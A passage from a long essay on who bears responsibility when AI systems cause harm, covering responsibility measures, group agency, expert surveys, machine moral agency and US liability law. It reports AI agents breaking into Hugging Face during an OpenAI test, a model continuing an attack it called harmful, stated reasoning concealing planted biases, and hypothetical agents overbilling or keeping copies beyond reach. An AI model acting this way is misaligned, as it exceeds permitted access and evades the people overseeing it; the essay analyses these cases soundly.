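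The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure each party's part in an outcome in *Responsibility and Blame* (2004). They count how many other things would have to change before the outcome depended on this party. If k is the smallest such number, the party's degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1)

A party that did not contribute to the outcome has degree 0. Unlike Douer and Meyer's main measure, this one applies to a single event.

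Suppose 11 people vote and one side wins 6 to 5. If any one of the six people in the majority had voted the other way, the result would have been different. No other votes need to change first, so k is 0 and each of the six has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11 to 0, five other people would have to switch, making it 6 to 5, before one more voter's switch could change the result. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6.

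The degrees add up to 6 in the close vote and to a little under 2 in the unanimous one, so they are not shares of a whole.

The same calculation works for a handover. Suppose 20 firms in a sector employ people to check their AI systems. If at least 12 drop their checkers, the colleges that train checkers will close, and oversight will end across the sector. All 20 drop them. The outcome would depend on any one firm only if eight others had kept their checkers, leaving exactly 12 that dropped them. So k is 8, and each firm's degree of responsibility is 1/9.

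| Firms that drop oversight | k | Degree of each of these firms |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 1 |
| 13 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 16 | 4 | 1/5 |
| 20 | 8 | 1/9 |

Suppose a regulator could have banned the change and every firm would have obeyed. A ban alone would then have saved oversight, so the regulator's degree of responsibility is 1. If only five firms would have obeyed, the other 15 would still have dropped their checkers. Four of those 15 would also have had to keep theirs for the ban to make the difference, so the regulator's degree would be 1/5. A regulator that nobody obeys therefore has less causal weight than one that firms obey, even if both made the same choice.

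### Why the number does not measure blame

The formula does not account for what anyone knew, intended or had a duty to do. If one firm's director knew that the colleges would close and another's had never thought about it, both firms would still have degree 1/9. So does a firm that spent a year persuading the others to drop oversight. The regulator has degree 1 even if the firms hid their plans from it and it had no reason to act.

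Chockler and Halpern therefore define a separate degree of blame, which depends on what a party believed. It is the average of the party's degree of responsibility in each situation it thought possible, weighted by how likely it thought that situation was. Suppose a director thought it equally likely that exactly 12 firms, including hers, would drop oversight and that all 20 would. Her firm's degree of blame is the average of 1 and 1/9, or about 0.56, although its degree of responsibility turned out to be 1/9.

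They give the example of a firing squad of ten in which only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. Wiener compared a similar arrangement to hiding behind a machine. These numbers don't reflect whether the marksmen wanted the prisoner dead, whether they could have refused to fire, or whether the execution was just.

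It is also odd that a firm's degree of responsibility falls as more firms join in. A director could point to her 1/9 and claim that she did little wrong. She might even claim that she did nothing wrong, since oversight would have ended regardless of what her firm did.

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it makes no difference by itself. He imagines a thousand torturers and a thousand victims. Each torturer presses a button that increases every victim's pain by an amount too small to notice. When all of them have pressed, the victims are in agony. If only the effects of each individual act counted, no torturer would have hurt anybody.

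By Parfit's argument, the director can't show that dropping oversight was harmless merely by pointing out that the other 19 firms were enough to end it, because every other director could say the same. Parfit identifies who harms people together by finding the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently. Here, any nine firms could have prevented it, since only 11 would then have dropped their checkers. Chockler and Halpern's number is 1 divided by the size of that group, so 1/9 means that nine firms, including the director's, would have had to keep their checkers.

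The argument does not prove that she had to keep her checkers if no one else did, since that might have bankrupted her firm without saving anything, as in the game with two firms. But she could have looked for eight others to join her or supported a ban. Parfit's argument also applies most clearly to people who know, or should know, what they are doing together. The torturers know that the victims are suffering, while a firm that hears nothing about its competitors' plans may not know that the colleges are about to close.

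### When a company decides what none of its directors wanted

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that some organisations are agents in their own right, with goals and judgements that can differ from those of their members. Suppose a bank will stop human checks on loans only if the software is accurate, the change is legal and customers can still appeal. Its three directors vote on each condition separately.

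| | Accurate? | Legal? | Appeals possible? | Would stop the checks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Every condition passes by two votes to one, so the bank stops the checks, even though all three directors think it should keep them. The procedure is defensible, because if the board let a vote on the final question decide, it would keep the checks after finding that every condition for stopping them had been met, and it could not give a consistent reason for doing so.

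List and Pettit hold that a group can be responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, has the information to judge it and controls what it does. The bank can meet all three conditions. Suppose the software turns out to be inaccurate and refuses loans to hundreds of couriers who would have repaid them. Director C was right about the software. The other two may have made an honest mistake about it, and they opposed the change for different reasons. Each director has some excuse, but the bank made the decision and may have had the test results that showed the problem.

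The directors may still be responsible, because they chose the voting procedure and could have reconsidered when they saw where it led. List and Pettit accept that members can also be responsible for how they organise a group and for carrying out its decisions.

Critics object that a company can't feel guilt or go to prison, and that a fine may hurt shareholders and staff who did nothing wrong. Executives could also blame the company for their own decisions, much as they might blame a machine. But if nobody could hold the company responsible, it would have less reason to correct a procedure that produces bad decisions and gives each member an excuse.

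OpenAI's failure to act on its warnings fits this pattern. The leaders responsible for incidents had apparently not heard what the on-call staff learned in June, so some individuals may deserve only a little blame for the restart in July. The company can still be at fault for having no reliable way to get the warning to people who could act on it.

The 20 firms, by contrast, have no board, shared procedure or joint goal, so they aren't a group agent unless they set up something like a trade association to decide for them. If a whole economy drifts into replacing people with machines, there may be no group to hold responsible, which makes Parfit's argument about people who cause harm together more important.

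### What happens when parties decide in turn

Rules about who decides, and in what order, can make it easier or harder to find one responsible party. Jiang and Naumov (2025) study this mathematically in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. As in their work on the polluting factories, they count a party as responsible if it could have prevented the outcome whatever others did. A responsibility gap occurs when no party meets this test, and diffusion occurs when more than one does.

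The test is stricter than Chockler and Halpern's measure. When all 20 firms drop oversight, the measure gives each firm a degree of responsibility of 1/9. Under the test, none of the firms is responsible, because none could have guaranteed a different outcome. Nobody is responsible at all unless a regulator could have stopped them. If the first eight firms keep their checkers and the last 12 drop them, each of the 12 could have saved oversight, so all 12 are responsible and each can blame the other 11.

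Jiang and Naumov use a dance competition to show how the order of decisions matters. The team of Ann, Bob and Charles must include a woman and a man wearing the same colour, and each dancer has a red, a white and a blue costume. If they choose without consulting one another and all wear different colours, the judges disqualify them. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so there is a responsibility gap.

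| Order of choice | Who is responsible if no colours match |
|---|---|
| All at once | Nobody |
| Ann, Bob, Charles | Bob and Charles, because either could have matched Ann |
| Bob, Charles, Ann | Ann alone, because she could have matched either man |

Making people decide in turn can ensure that somebody is responsible, but it may also make several people responsible, who can then blame one another. A well-chosen order sometimes leaves exactly one person responsible. Traffic rules apply this idea when they require one driver to give way at a junction.

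No order of decisions ensures that someone is responsible in every case. In many American states, a prisoner on death row gets clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If the board votes first and refuses, the governor can't save the prisoner. But the board couldn't have guaranteed that he would live either, because the governor might have refused. If he turns out to be innocent, neither is responsible for his death on this test. The same is true if the governor decides first. An AI safeguard that works only if both the developer and the deployer switch it on has the same problem. If the developer leaves it off, neither could have guaranteed safety.

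Responsibility that is already spread among several parties also stays spread whatever order they act in. If a dangerous system can run only when the developer, the deployer and the user all go ahead, any of them could have stopped it, whether they acted first or last.

Giving one party the whole decision leaves no gaps in responsibility and does not diffuse it, because that party is then responsible for everything. This would be a poor general policy because it would make blame clear by concentrating power. A narrower and more attractive version would give a regulator the power to stop a particular system. The regulator would be responsible for failing to use that power, but would not run the companies.

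Group responsibility is another way to close a responsibility gap. If only factories B and C dump their waste, they are responsible as a group, because together they could have saved the fish. Jiang and Naumov point out that this again spreads the blame across both factories, whereas only B is responsible under the approach they propose.

They also prove that checking an arrangement for these flaws can be very hard, even if each party acts only once, in a fixed order. Five parties with two options each produce 32 combinations, but 60 parties produce more than a billion billion. Shortcuts may work in particular cases, but no method is fast in every case unless a widely held assumption in computer science is wrong. In general, checking for gaps appears to be harder than checking for diffusion, yet checking that an arrangement has neither flaw is no harder than checking for diffusion alone.

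The proofs apply to any mixture of people and machines, but Jiang and Naumov think legal and moral responsibility for an artificial agent's actions should probably pass to its owners and manufacturers for now.

### Whom experts expect to act

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts who is responsible for dealing with 24 kinds of risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give ratings anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their ratings. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them.

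The experts rated the responsibility of seven kinds of actor from 1 ("not at all responsible") to 5 ("primarily responsible"). Developers of general-purpose AI had median ratings of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks, as did governance actors (governments, regulators and standards bodies) on most of them. People affected by AI who do not necessarily use it had medians of 2 to 3 on most risks, although the experts considered them and users the most vulnerable.

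One of the 24 risks, loss of human agency, is close to what handover means here. It covers both people delegating key decisions to AI systems and AI decisions that reduce people's control over their lives. Experts rated only the risks they knew about. For this one, 127 claimed expertise, and only two other risks had more experts.

Saeri and colleagues define responsibility as a combination of obligation (how far an actor should lead efforts to address the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it causes or contributes to the harm). The experts gave one rating for all three, so the ratings do not measure blame. A regulator could get a 5 because it has the power and duty to act, even if it had done nothing to create the risk.

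AI systems were not among the seven actors either, so experts who thought a machine could bear some responsibility could not show this in their ratings. The results support the claim that people and their institutions have the main duty to prevent harm, but the experts could not have assigned that duty to anything else.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's website, uses "responsibility gap" for the mismatch between those most exposed and those most responsible. Philosophers use the term for cases in which no one can properly be held responsible, which such a mismatch doesn't imply. Airline passengers are more exposed to crashes than the engineers who must prevent them, but the engineers are still responsible.

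Some of the experts disagreed with the general pattern. One would hold users more responsible than developers for discrimination by AI systems. This expert compared general-purpose AI to a knife and argued that manufacturers would make only blunt knives if the law blamed them for stabbings. The comparison works better for a program that follows orders than for an agent that chooses its own steps, because a knife has no part in deciding how it is used. Another expert compared developers to social media companies, which can limit false information more effectively than the individuals who share it.

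The panel was not a random sample. About 79% of the experts whose region was known came from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a study of AI risk may be more worried about it than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues also think much of the disagreement about responsibility is about values, so more facts would not settle it.

They see an advantage in spreading responsibility over several actors, since a deployer may catch a fault that a developer missed. But if each actor relies on the others, it can happen that nobody accepts responsibility. They suggest that developers and governance actors should keep the main responsibility while the others add protection.

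The two groups with the highest ratings could also fail together. Competition gives developers a reason to neglect precautions and to press governments for weaker rules. If the 20 firms had successfully lobbied legislators to abolish the regulator's power to ban the change, the regulator could not have prevented it, and more of the responsibility would lie with the firms and those legislators.

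## Whether a machine could be responsible itself

The expert survey did not ask whether AI systems could bear any responsibility themselves. A machine can be causally responsible for harm, as worn brake pads can, but to be morally responsible it would have to be a fit target of blame. The conditions that philosophers propose for this come down to roughly four:

1. It understands moral reasons, for example that deceiving a confused customer wrongs him.
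2. It controls its acts by those reasons.
3. It can answer for its acts by giving the reasons behind them.
4. It is open to sanction, so that blame or punishment means something to it.

These conditions go well beyond the minimal account of agency, which a cat satisfies. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) similarly treats free will as necessary for moral responsibility but not sufficient, since a responsible agent must also be able to think in moral terms. It defines free will as the capacity to act intentionally, choose between alternatives and control the resulting actions.

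### How far current systems meet the conditions

Current systems come closest to understanding moral reasons. In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) used a collection of dilemmas for which professional philosophers had listed the points a good analysis should cover. When earlier researchers compared models' free-form answers with these lists, strong models scored only about 60 to 75%. Zhu and Lazar instead asked models to write the lists themselves, and those from three leading models covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' points. They also found that 44% of the philosophers' points were too specific by the collection's own rules. Rewriting these raised the models' average score from 71% to 89%.

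Four small models did nearly as well at writing lists, covering 81 to 86% of the points. The test may therefore measure little more than knowledge of what people usually say about such dilemmas. AI models also did the scoring. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) found that models generally outperformed non-experts on standard moral stories, but warned that these stories already highlight the morally relevant facts. A loan officer, by contrast, has to notice the relevant fact in a long file before she can weigh it.

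There is less evidence that models act on the moral reasons they can list. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine models in three simulated jobs. In one, an agent monitoring an industrial site detects a chemical leak. Its instructions are to wait for a legal review, but an engineer asks it to intervene at once. The researchers counted neither choice as correct. They wrote each scenario in five wordings with the same morally relevant facts, raised the stakes in five steps, and ran each combination 100 times.

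A system that acts on moral reasons should not change its choice just because a scenario is reworded. But in the worst case, rewording alone changed how often a model chose an action by 99 percentage points, and eight of the nine models shifted by more than 50 points at least once. The models often responded to the stakes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended an upgrade to a confused elderly customer in 96% of runs when it cost very little, and in 2% when it cost half the customer's monthly pension. Yet in another scenario, the same model insisted on giving a customer details of a data policy after the legal team had said those details might be wrong and the customer had asked to read the policy online.

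Libert and colleagues conclude that no model behaved coherently in all three jobs. They did not test people, whose moral judgements also shift with wording, and newer models may do better. Consistency would not prove understanding, since several smaller models scored close to the maximum on the chemical leak by doing what the engineer asked, however high the stakes. Mythos 5 showed a plainer failure of control, because it described continuing its attack as harmful and then continued.

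Answering for an act means giving the reasons one acted on, and a model's explanation may not do that, however fluent it is. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) found that 13 models overwhelmingly used the language of mature moral principle, regardless of their size, and that some models' choices didn't match their stated reasons. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) reviews evidence that a model's written reasoning can justify a bias planted by researchers without mentioning that bias. Tools for examining a model's internal workings can't yet confirm that a verdict rests on moral considerations. People also make up reasons afterwards, so answering for an act can't require perfect self-knowledge, but it does require some connection between the stated reasons and the act.

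Openness to sanction is the hardest condition for current systems to meet. Developers can switch a model off or retrain it, but this looks more like repair than punishment. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) points out that engineers can easily design a system to respond to incentives and just as easily design it to stop responding to them. In *No One to Blame* (2026), which quotes people who work in AI, the reasons AI systems can't bear moral responsibility include that they have no concept of punishment and can't learn from sanctions. The claim about learning is too strong, because training with penalties changes a model's behaviour. But the developer chooses the penalties and can later undo their effect.

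### Whether consciousness is required

If punishment has to hurt, only a conscious being can be punished. *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* holds that praise and censure are rational responses only to beings that can experience states such as pride and shame. Hatcher, in *Blameworthiness, Control, and Consciousness*, argues that people are to blame only for what they do in response to a reason they are conscious of. He begins with Ken Parks, a Canadian who drove to his mother-in-law's house one night in 1987 and killed her, apparently while sleepwalking, and was acquitted by a jury.

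The philosopher Jen Semler disagrees. A moral agent must be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand them, and Semler argues that none of these abilities requires consciousness. The Parks case doesn't settle the matter, because a sleepwalker probably can't respond to moral reasons either, and that alone would excuse him. But Bernáth (2021) objects in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?* that most philosophers who share Semler's conclusion rely on roughly the same argument, and that it is insufficient.

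If responsibility requires consciousness, nobody can currently show that a machine is responsible, because there is no accepted test for consciousness in machines. If it doesn't, developers might one day build a responsible machine and test it by what it does.

### The comparison with companies

Companies have no consciousness of their own, yet many people hold them responsible. Christian List, who wrote *Group Agency* with Philip Pettit, extended their argument to machines in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). A critical comment on it, *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, sets out his reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

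1. Companies and autonomous AI systems both represent the world, have goals and act on them.
2. Both can cause harm for which no individual is fully responsible, even if everyone involved was careful.
3. Society closes this gap for companies by making sure that the company itself can bear responsibility.
4. Regulators should therefore allow autonomous AI in high-stakes uses only if it can function as a moral agent, or if somebody has agreed in advance to take on the liability.

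List's moral machine would make and respond to moral judgements, have the relevant information, and control its actions. He claims only that such a machine is possible in principle.

The comment objects that this rule could deny patients a medical system that diagnosed better than doctors, because the system couldn't make moral judgements and nobody would accept liability for it. It also questions whether the comparison supports the alternative of advance agreement. Directors control their company and have agreed to answer for it, but perhaps nobody has comparable control over a system that keeps learning after a hospital buys it. *Is Corporate Responsibility Relevant to Artificial Intelligence Responsibility?* (Bhargava and Velasquez, 2019) also rejects the company as a model.

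If a bank treats couriers unfairly, its directors can understand the complaint, feel ashamed and vote to change the policy. The bank may be able to answer for itself only because its members can do these things. An AI system has no members, so it would need these abilities itself.

### Personhood as a practical tool

In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that societies assign for practical reasons and can divide as needed. They set aside the question of what machines really are. On their view, a society could, for example, make an AI system answerable for damage without giving it a vote or deciding whether it is conscious.

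Suppose an AI agent earns enough to pay its own server costs and harms somebody years after its owner has died. The victim has nobody to sue. When a ship's owner is abroad or hides behind a chain of companies, courts can already arrest the ship itself and sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could likewise seize the agent's money or "arrest" its software. Rights can be assigned for practical reasons too. New Zealand gave the Whanganui River legal personhood in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious.

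The ship is an imperfect precedent because, unlike the agent, it can't be copied. If the agent had spent its money and copies of it were running on servers in six countries, the court might find almost nothing to seize.

Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant argued against such proposals in 2017, after the European Parliament asked for a study of "electronic persons". They accept that the law can make almost anything a person, and can give it some legal rights and duties without others. But they fear that people would use machines to escape the consequences of their own conduct. They cite as a warning the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the world tin market. When the price collapsed, the council could not pay its debts, and its creditors could not make the states pay because their contracts were with the council.

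An AI company could similarly make its riskiest system a separate legal person, give it very little money and let it take the blame. If a human debtor can't pay, a court may have other means, such as prison in some cases, but these would not work on a machine. Even without such a scheme, a machine that nobody directed could violate people's rights and leave them without a remedy. *Beyond Personhood* (2025) reports that scholars remain divided. Some think limited legal standing for high-risk systems would make it easier to assign liability and discourage careless design, while others fear it would shield the people behind those systems from liability.

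Legal personhood for machines would be most useful when a system has no maker or owner, which is also when the objection to it is weakest. Lawmakers could restrict personhood to such systems, but this would reward makers who hid their connection to one. Courts can arrest a ship without finding that the ship did wrong, and legal personhood likewise wouldn't show that a machine deserved blame.

### Whom people blame

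How people assign blame is a separate question from who deserves it. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 participants. Participants read that a two-member team at a bank had made a mistake with loans, such as discriminating against applicants. The team was either two people or a person and an AI system, and the story did not show which member was at fault. Participants then rated, on a slider from 0 to 100, how responsible one human member was compared with the other member. In some versions, that human was the participant.

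| Experiment | Participants | Human's score with an AI partner | Human's score with a human partner | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: judging oneself | 302 | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2: judging another, serious harm | 602 in both versions | about 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2: judging another, minor harm | | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3: judging oneself | 296 | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4: judging another | 601 in both versions | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
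| 4: judging oneself | | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. In every comparison, participants put more responsibility on the human when the partner was an AI system, even when they were that human.

In the second experiment, participants also thought the AI had less freedom to act than the person, and this statistically accounted for a little under half of the shift. In the fourth, participants' views of how much of a mind the AI had did not explain the shift. Nyilasy and colleagues did not register their plans in advance, and all the stories were about bank loans, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

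Other researchers have found the opposite. Nyilasy and colleagues cite studies in which people readily blamed an AI system, or blamed it more than a person for the same error. In most of those studies, participants judged a person or a machine acting alone. When the two share a task, people may assume that the human was in charge. If perceived freedom influences these judgements, people may blame machines more as the machines become more autonomous, whether or not the machines deserve it.

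### Why blaming a machine need not excuse anyone

The slider made participants divide a fixed amount of responsibility, so they could put more on the person only by putting less on the machine. Outside the experiment, blame has no fixed total. With the two burglars who stole a safe together, for example, blaming one more doesn't require blaming the other less.

If a commander orders a soldier to shoot a prisoner and he obeys, both can be fully to blame. But a soldier can understand that the order is wrong, refuse it and stand trial. If an autonomous weapon that can't do these things replaces him, the commander may be the only one left to blame. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) argues that the commander keeps control because she could choose whether to activate the weapon. But that choice didn't give her control over whom it killed, so blaming her for those deaths still requires tracing the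 blame back to her decision to activate it.

When a salesman forges signatures, both he and his manager can be to blame. But he chose to take the job and can lose his wages and reputation, while an AI agent accepted no terms and has no wages to lose. An employer can also test thousands of copies of an agent before using it and retrain it afterwards, which it can't do with staff. The employer may therefore bear more responsibility for an agent's acts than for an employee's.

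Parents become less responsible for what a child does as the child grows up because they lose control, rather than because responsibility passes to the child. This would happen even if the child never learned right from wrong. The comparison with AI fails because parents are supposed to give up control, since a grown child has a right to run his own life. Developers have no such duty to current systems, as far as anyone can show, and they shape a system far more deliberately than parents shape a child. A developer who gives up control therefore needs a better justification than a parent does.

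### When people would be less responsible

People's responsibility depends on their own control and knowledge, so it could decline even if no machine ever became responsible. That would leave responsibility gaps. Four changes would weaken the claim that people are primarily responsible, though to different degrees.

If systems set their own goals, their owners would no longer control those goals, and could foresee only in general terms that the systems might cause harm. An owner would then be less to blame for a particular act. Her blame would depend mainly on whether she should have released such a system, and whether she ignored signs of trouble while she could still stop it. By late 2026, this had only partly happened. The agents that attacked Hugging Face chose harmful acts nobody had ordered, but they were trying to pass a test people had set.

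Losing the ability to stop a system would weaken the claim much more. People might foresee exactly what it would do and still be unable to prevent it. Like the third generation born into dependence, they would be to blame only if an earlier choice of theirs had led to it. In the known incidents of 2026, people could still stop the agents once they knew about them, though OpenAI was slow to find out about its own. An off switch is also of little use to a bank that can't lend without its software.

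If AI systems built their successors, people would control the later ones only through the earlier ones. If each system had a 95% chance of passing on a goal unchanged, the goal would have only about a 60% chance of surviving ten generations, and people might not know at which step it changed. The original engineers would have little control over the latest system and might not know what it would do. If they knew this might happen, they could still be to blame for letting the process continue without checks. At Anthropic, where Claude led about a quarter of AI research work by August 2026, people still supervised that work and could check it.

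A system that owned money could pay for its own computing power, so people couldn't stop it by refusing to fund it. It could also hire people and buy services its makers had never considered, which would make its effects harder to foresee. Victims might be able to claim compensation from its funds, but its makers would be no less to blame. The self-funding agent that Leibo and colleagues describe is a thought experiment, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face still depended on OpenAI's computers. Wealth alone would change little, because people who could switch off a rich system would still be responsible for leaving it on. Wealth would matter much more if the system could use it to keep copies running where nobody could reach them.

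## Whom the law holds liable

The law treats an AI system as property, however rich or independent it becomes. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a guide from the law firm Dickinson Wright, points out that nobody can sue, fine or imprison an AI system. Victims therefore have to bring their claims against a person or an organisation. In 2022 Idaho passed a statute that denies personhood to AI, and Utah did the same in 2024. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also bar AI systems from owning property or serving as company directors.

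Companies have tried to blame their software. In 2024, Air Canada argued before a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot on its website was itself responsible for giving a passenger a wrong answer. The tribunal held the airline responsible for what the chatbot had written.

The rule also removes one route to compensation. An employer normally pays for the wrongs its staff commit in their work, even if it supervised them carefully. The law professor Gabriel Weil notes in The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* that OpenAI would have been liable if one of its employees had broken into Hugging Face. But an AI agent cannot commit a legal wrong, so a company is not liable for its agent's actions in the same way. The victim must show that the company itself did something wrong, or find a rule that makes it pay regardless.

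The law on contracts is simpler. Nearly every American state has adopted a law under which an "electronic agent" can bind its user to a deal that no human reviewed. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), another law firm, gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and may well have to pay for the room she gets, even though it is much more expensive than she expected.

### Carelessness

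To win a negligence claim, a victim must show that the defendant had a duty to take care, failed to do so, and thereby caused harm that the defendant should have foreseen. Scarcella and Merken (2026) report in a Reuters explainer, *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, that civil suits over break-ins by AI agents would most likely be negligence claims.

The American judge Learned Hand put the standard of care into a formula in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

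B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, L is the size of the loss and P is the probability of the loss that the precaution would remove. Suppose live monitoring of a test costs $1 million and lowers the chance of a $50 million break-in from 5% to 1%. It prevents an expected loss of $2 million, so a company that leaves it out is negligent.

When an agent acts without orders, the company can say that nobody could have predicted what it would do. This is the legal form of Matthias's argument about learning machines. The defence gets weaker with each incident. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that proving foreseeability "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen". According to Pinsent Masons, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts, concluded in a non-binding statement that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to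 be liable under English law.

A claim can also fail because courts often refuse to compensate purely financial losses. Several companies may have contributed to the harm, and each can sue the others over its share. Under negligence law, a company that took reasonable care also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has a reason to run its agents carefully but little reason to run fewer of them.

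### Defective products and dangerous activities

Under product liability, a claimant must show that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but need not show that the maker was careless. In the United States, proving a defect often means showing that a safer design was feasible. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, but in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against a chatbot company go forward.

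This theory fits an agent that wipes the files of the customer who bought it. It fits the attack on Hugging Face poorly, because most of those agents ran on a research model that OpenAI had never sold. It also would not help the courier whose bank refused him a loan, since product liability mainly covers injuries and damaged property.

Strict liability goes further and makes the defendant pay even if it was careful and nothing was defective. Courts apply it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to keeping wild animals. In the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026), Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security officer at the software company Ivanti, compared AI developers to a tiger's owner, who is responsible for not putting a lock on the cage. His example describes negligence, though, because under the traditional rule a tiger's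 owner has to pay even if the cage had a good lock.

Strict liability would remove the argument over foreseeability. It would also make companies liable for accidents that careful testing does not prevent, giving them a reason to run fewer dangerous tests. But a court would first have to decide that running AI agents is abnormally dangerous, which is plausible for a test of hacking ability but far-fetched for a program that books hotels. The victim would still have to prove a loss and show that the agent caused it.

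### A crime that nobody intended

Most serious crimes require a guilty state of mind, which lawyers call scienter or mens rea. Mondaq's *Agentic AI And The Looming Problem Of Criminal Scienter* describes a hypothetical struggling hospital that has an AI agent assign billing codes and send invoices. If the agent inflated the bills to bring in more money, a prosecutor would have to find a person who knew of the overbilling or intended it, and there might be no such person.

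The same difficulty arises under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking. A company that sues under it must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, and must usually prove losses of at least $5,000 in a year. According to Scarcella and Merken, no court had considered how to establish intent when an AI program rather than a human breaks in.

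Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests a way around the problem. One part of the CFAA punishes people who recklessly damage a computer, and this might cover a company that disabled safeguards while leaving its models with an outside connection. However, the same provision applies only to someone who "intentionally accesses" the computer, so reckless access is not enough.

In 1988, Robert Morris released a program that spread out of control across the early internet. He did not mean to cause damage, but he did mean the program to enter other people's machines, and a court convicted him. In August 2026, a federal appeals court considered a different kind of case in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (Smith, 2026). Perplexity sells a browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its user. Amazon objected, and a lower court had barred the assistant from the site.

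The appeals court lifted the ban on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains the court's reasoning. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer, which means a person, not a tool. The assistant takes screenshots of the browser window on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity, whose servers send back instructions. Because those servers never contact Amazon's directly, the user was the person who accessed Amazon's system.

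| Case | What entered the computers | Who meant it to enter |
|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | A program he wrote | Morris |
| Perplexity, 2026 | A browser with an AI assistant | The user, who had an Amazon account |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Agents taking a test | Nobody, as far as the public record shows |

The ruling protects developers less than it may seem to. The court was deciding on a preliminary order, so it judged only who was likely to win. It left claims in contract and negligence open, and it allowed that the result might differ for an agent that had more autonomy or contacted a website's servers directly. OpenAI could not point to a customer who had sent its agents to Hugging Face. If the access must be attributed to a person, OpenAI is the obvious candidate, but the question of intent remains. The law firm Shumaker expects courts to face this problem under any statute that depends on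 what a person "knows" or "intends".

Criminal charges over the 2026 break-ins therefore look unlikely. Calo said a company would have to be at least reckless, which he described as being substantially certain that the crime would occur and going ahead anyway. Recklessness usually means consciously ignoring a serious risk, a less strict standard under which the warnings at OpenAI would count for more. The FBI's director, Kash Patel, told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. Under that policy, the bureau would leave careless developers to the civil courts.

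### California's rule and the proposals in Congress

California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars the excuse that Air Canada tried. Since 1 January 2026, defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The act leaves other defences in place, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. A company can't avoid liability by blaming the agent, but it can argue that it could not have foreseen what the agent did, using much the same evidence. The plaintiff must still prove her case. The act matters most where the company has no better defence than blaming the agent.

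A lawsuit now before a San Francisco court relies on this act. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, sued OpenAI on 29 September over the attack on Hugging Face. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST argues that OpenAI broke California's hacking law because it "knowingly" accessed Hugging Face's systems or caused others to do so. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the agents, but LASST must still prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

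LASST may lose before a court reaches that question. It does not claim to have been hacked by an agent, according to California Political Review's *Advocates sue OpenAI over Hugging Face hack under California anti-hacking law* (2026), and it is suing under the state's unfair competition law, which generally requires a private plaintiff to have lost money or property. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said he acted because Hugging Face had indicated that it would not sue and Nvidia had agreed to buy the company. Public officials do not face the same requirement. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, as TRT Haber and IBTimes UK reported, and Florida's has sued both the company and Sam Altman personally, according to Dickinson Wright. Florida wants the court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without safeguards approved by a third party.

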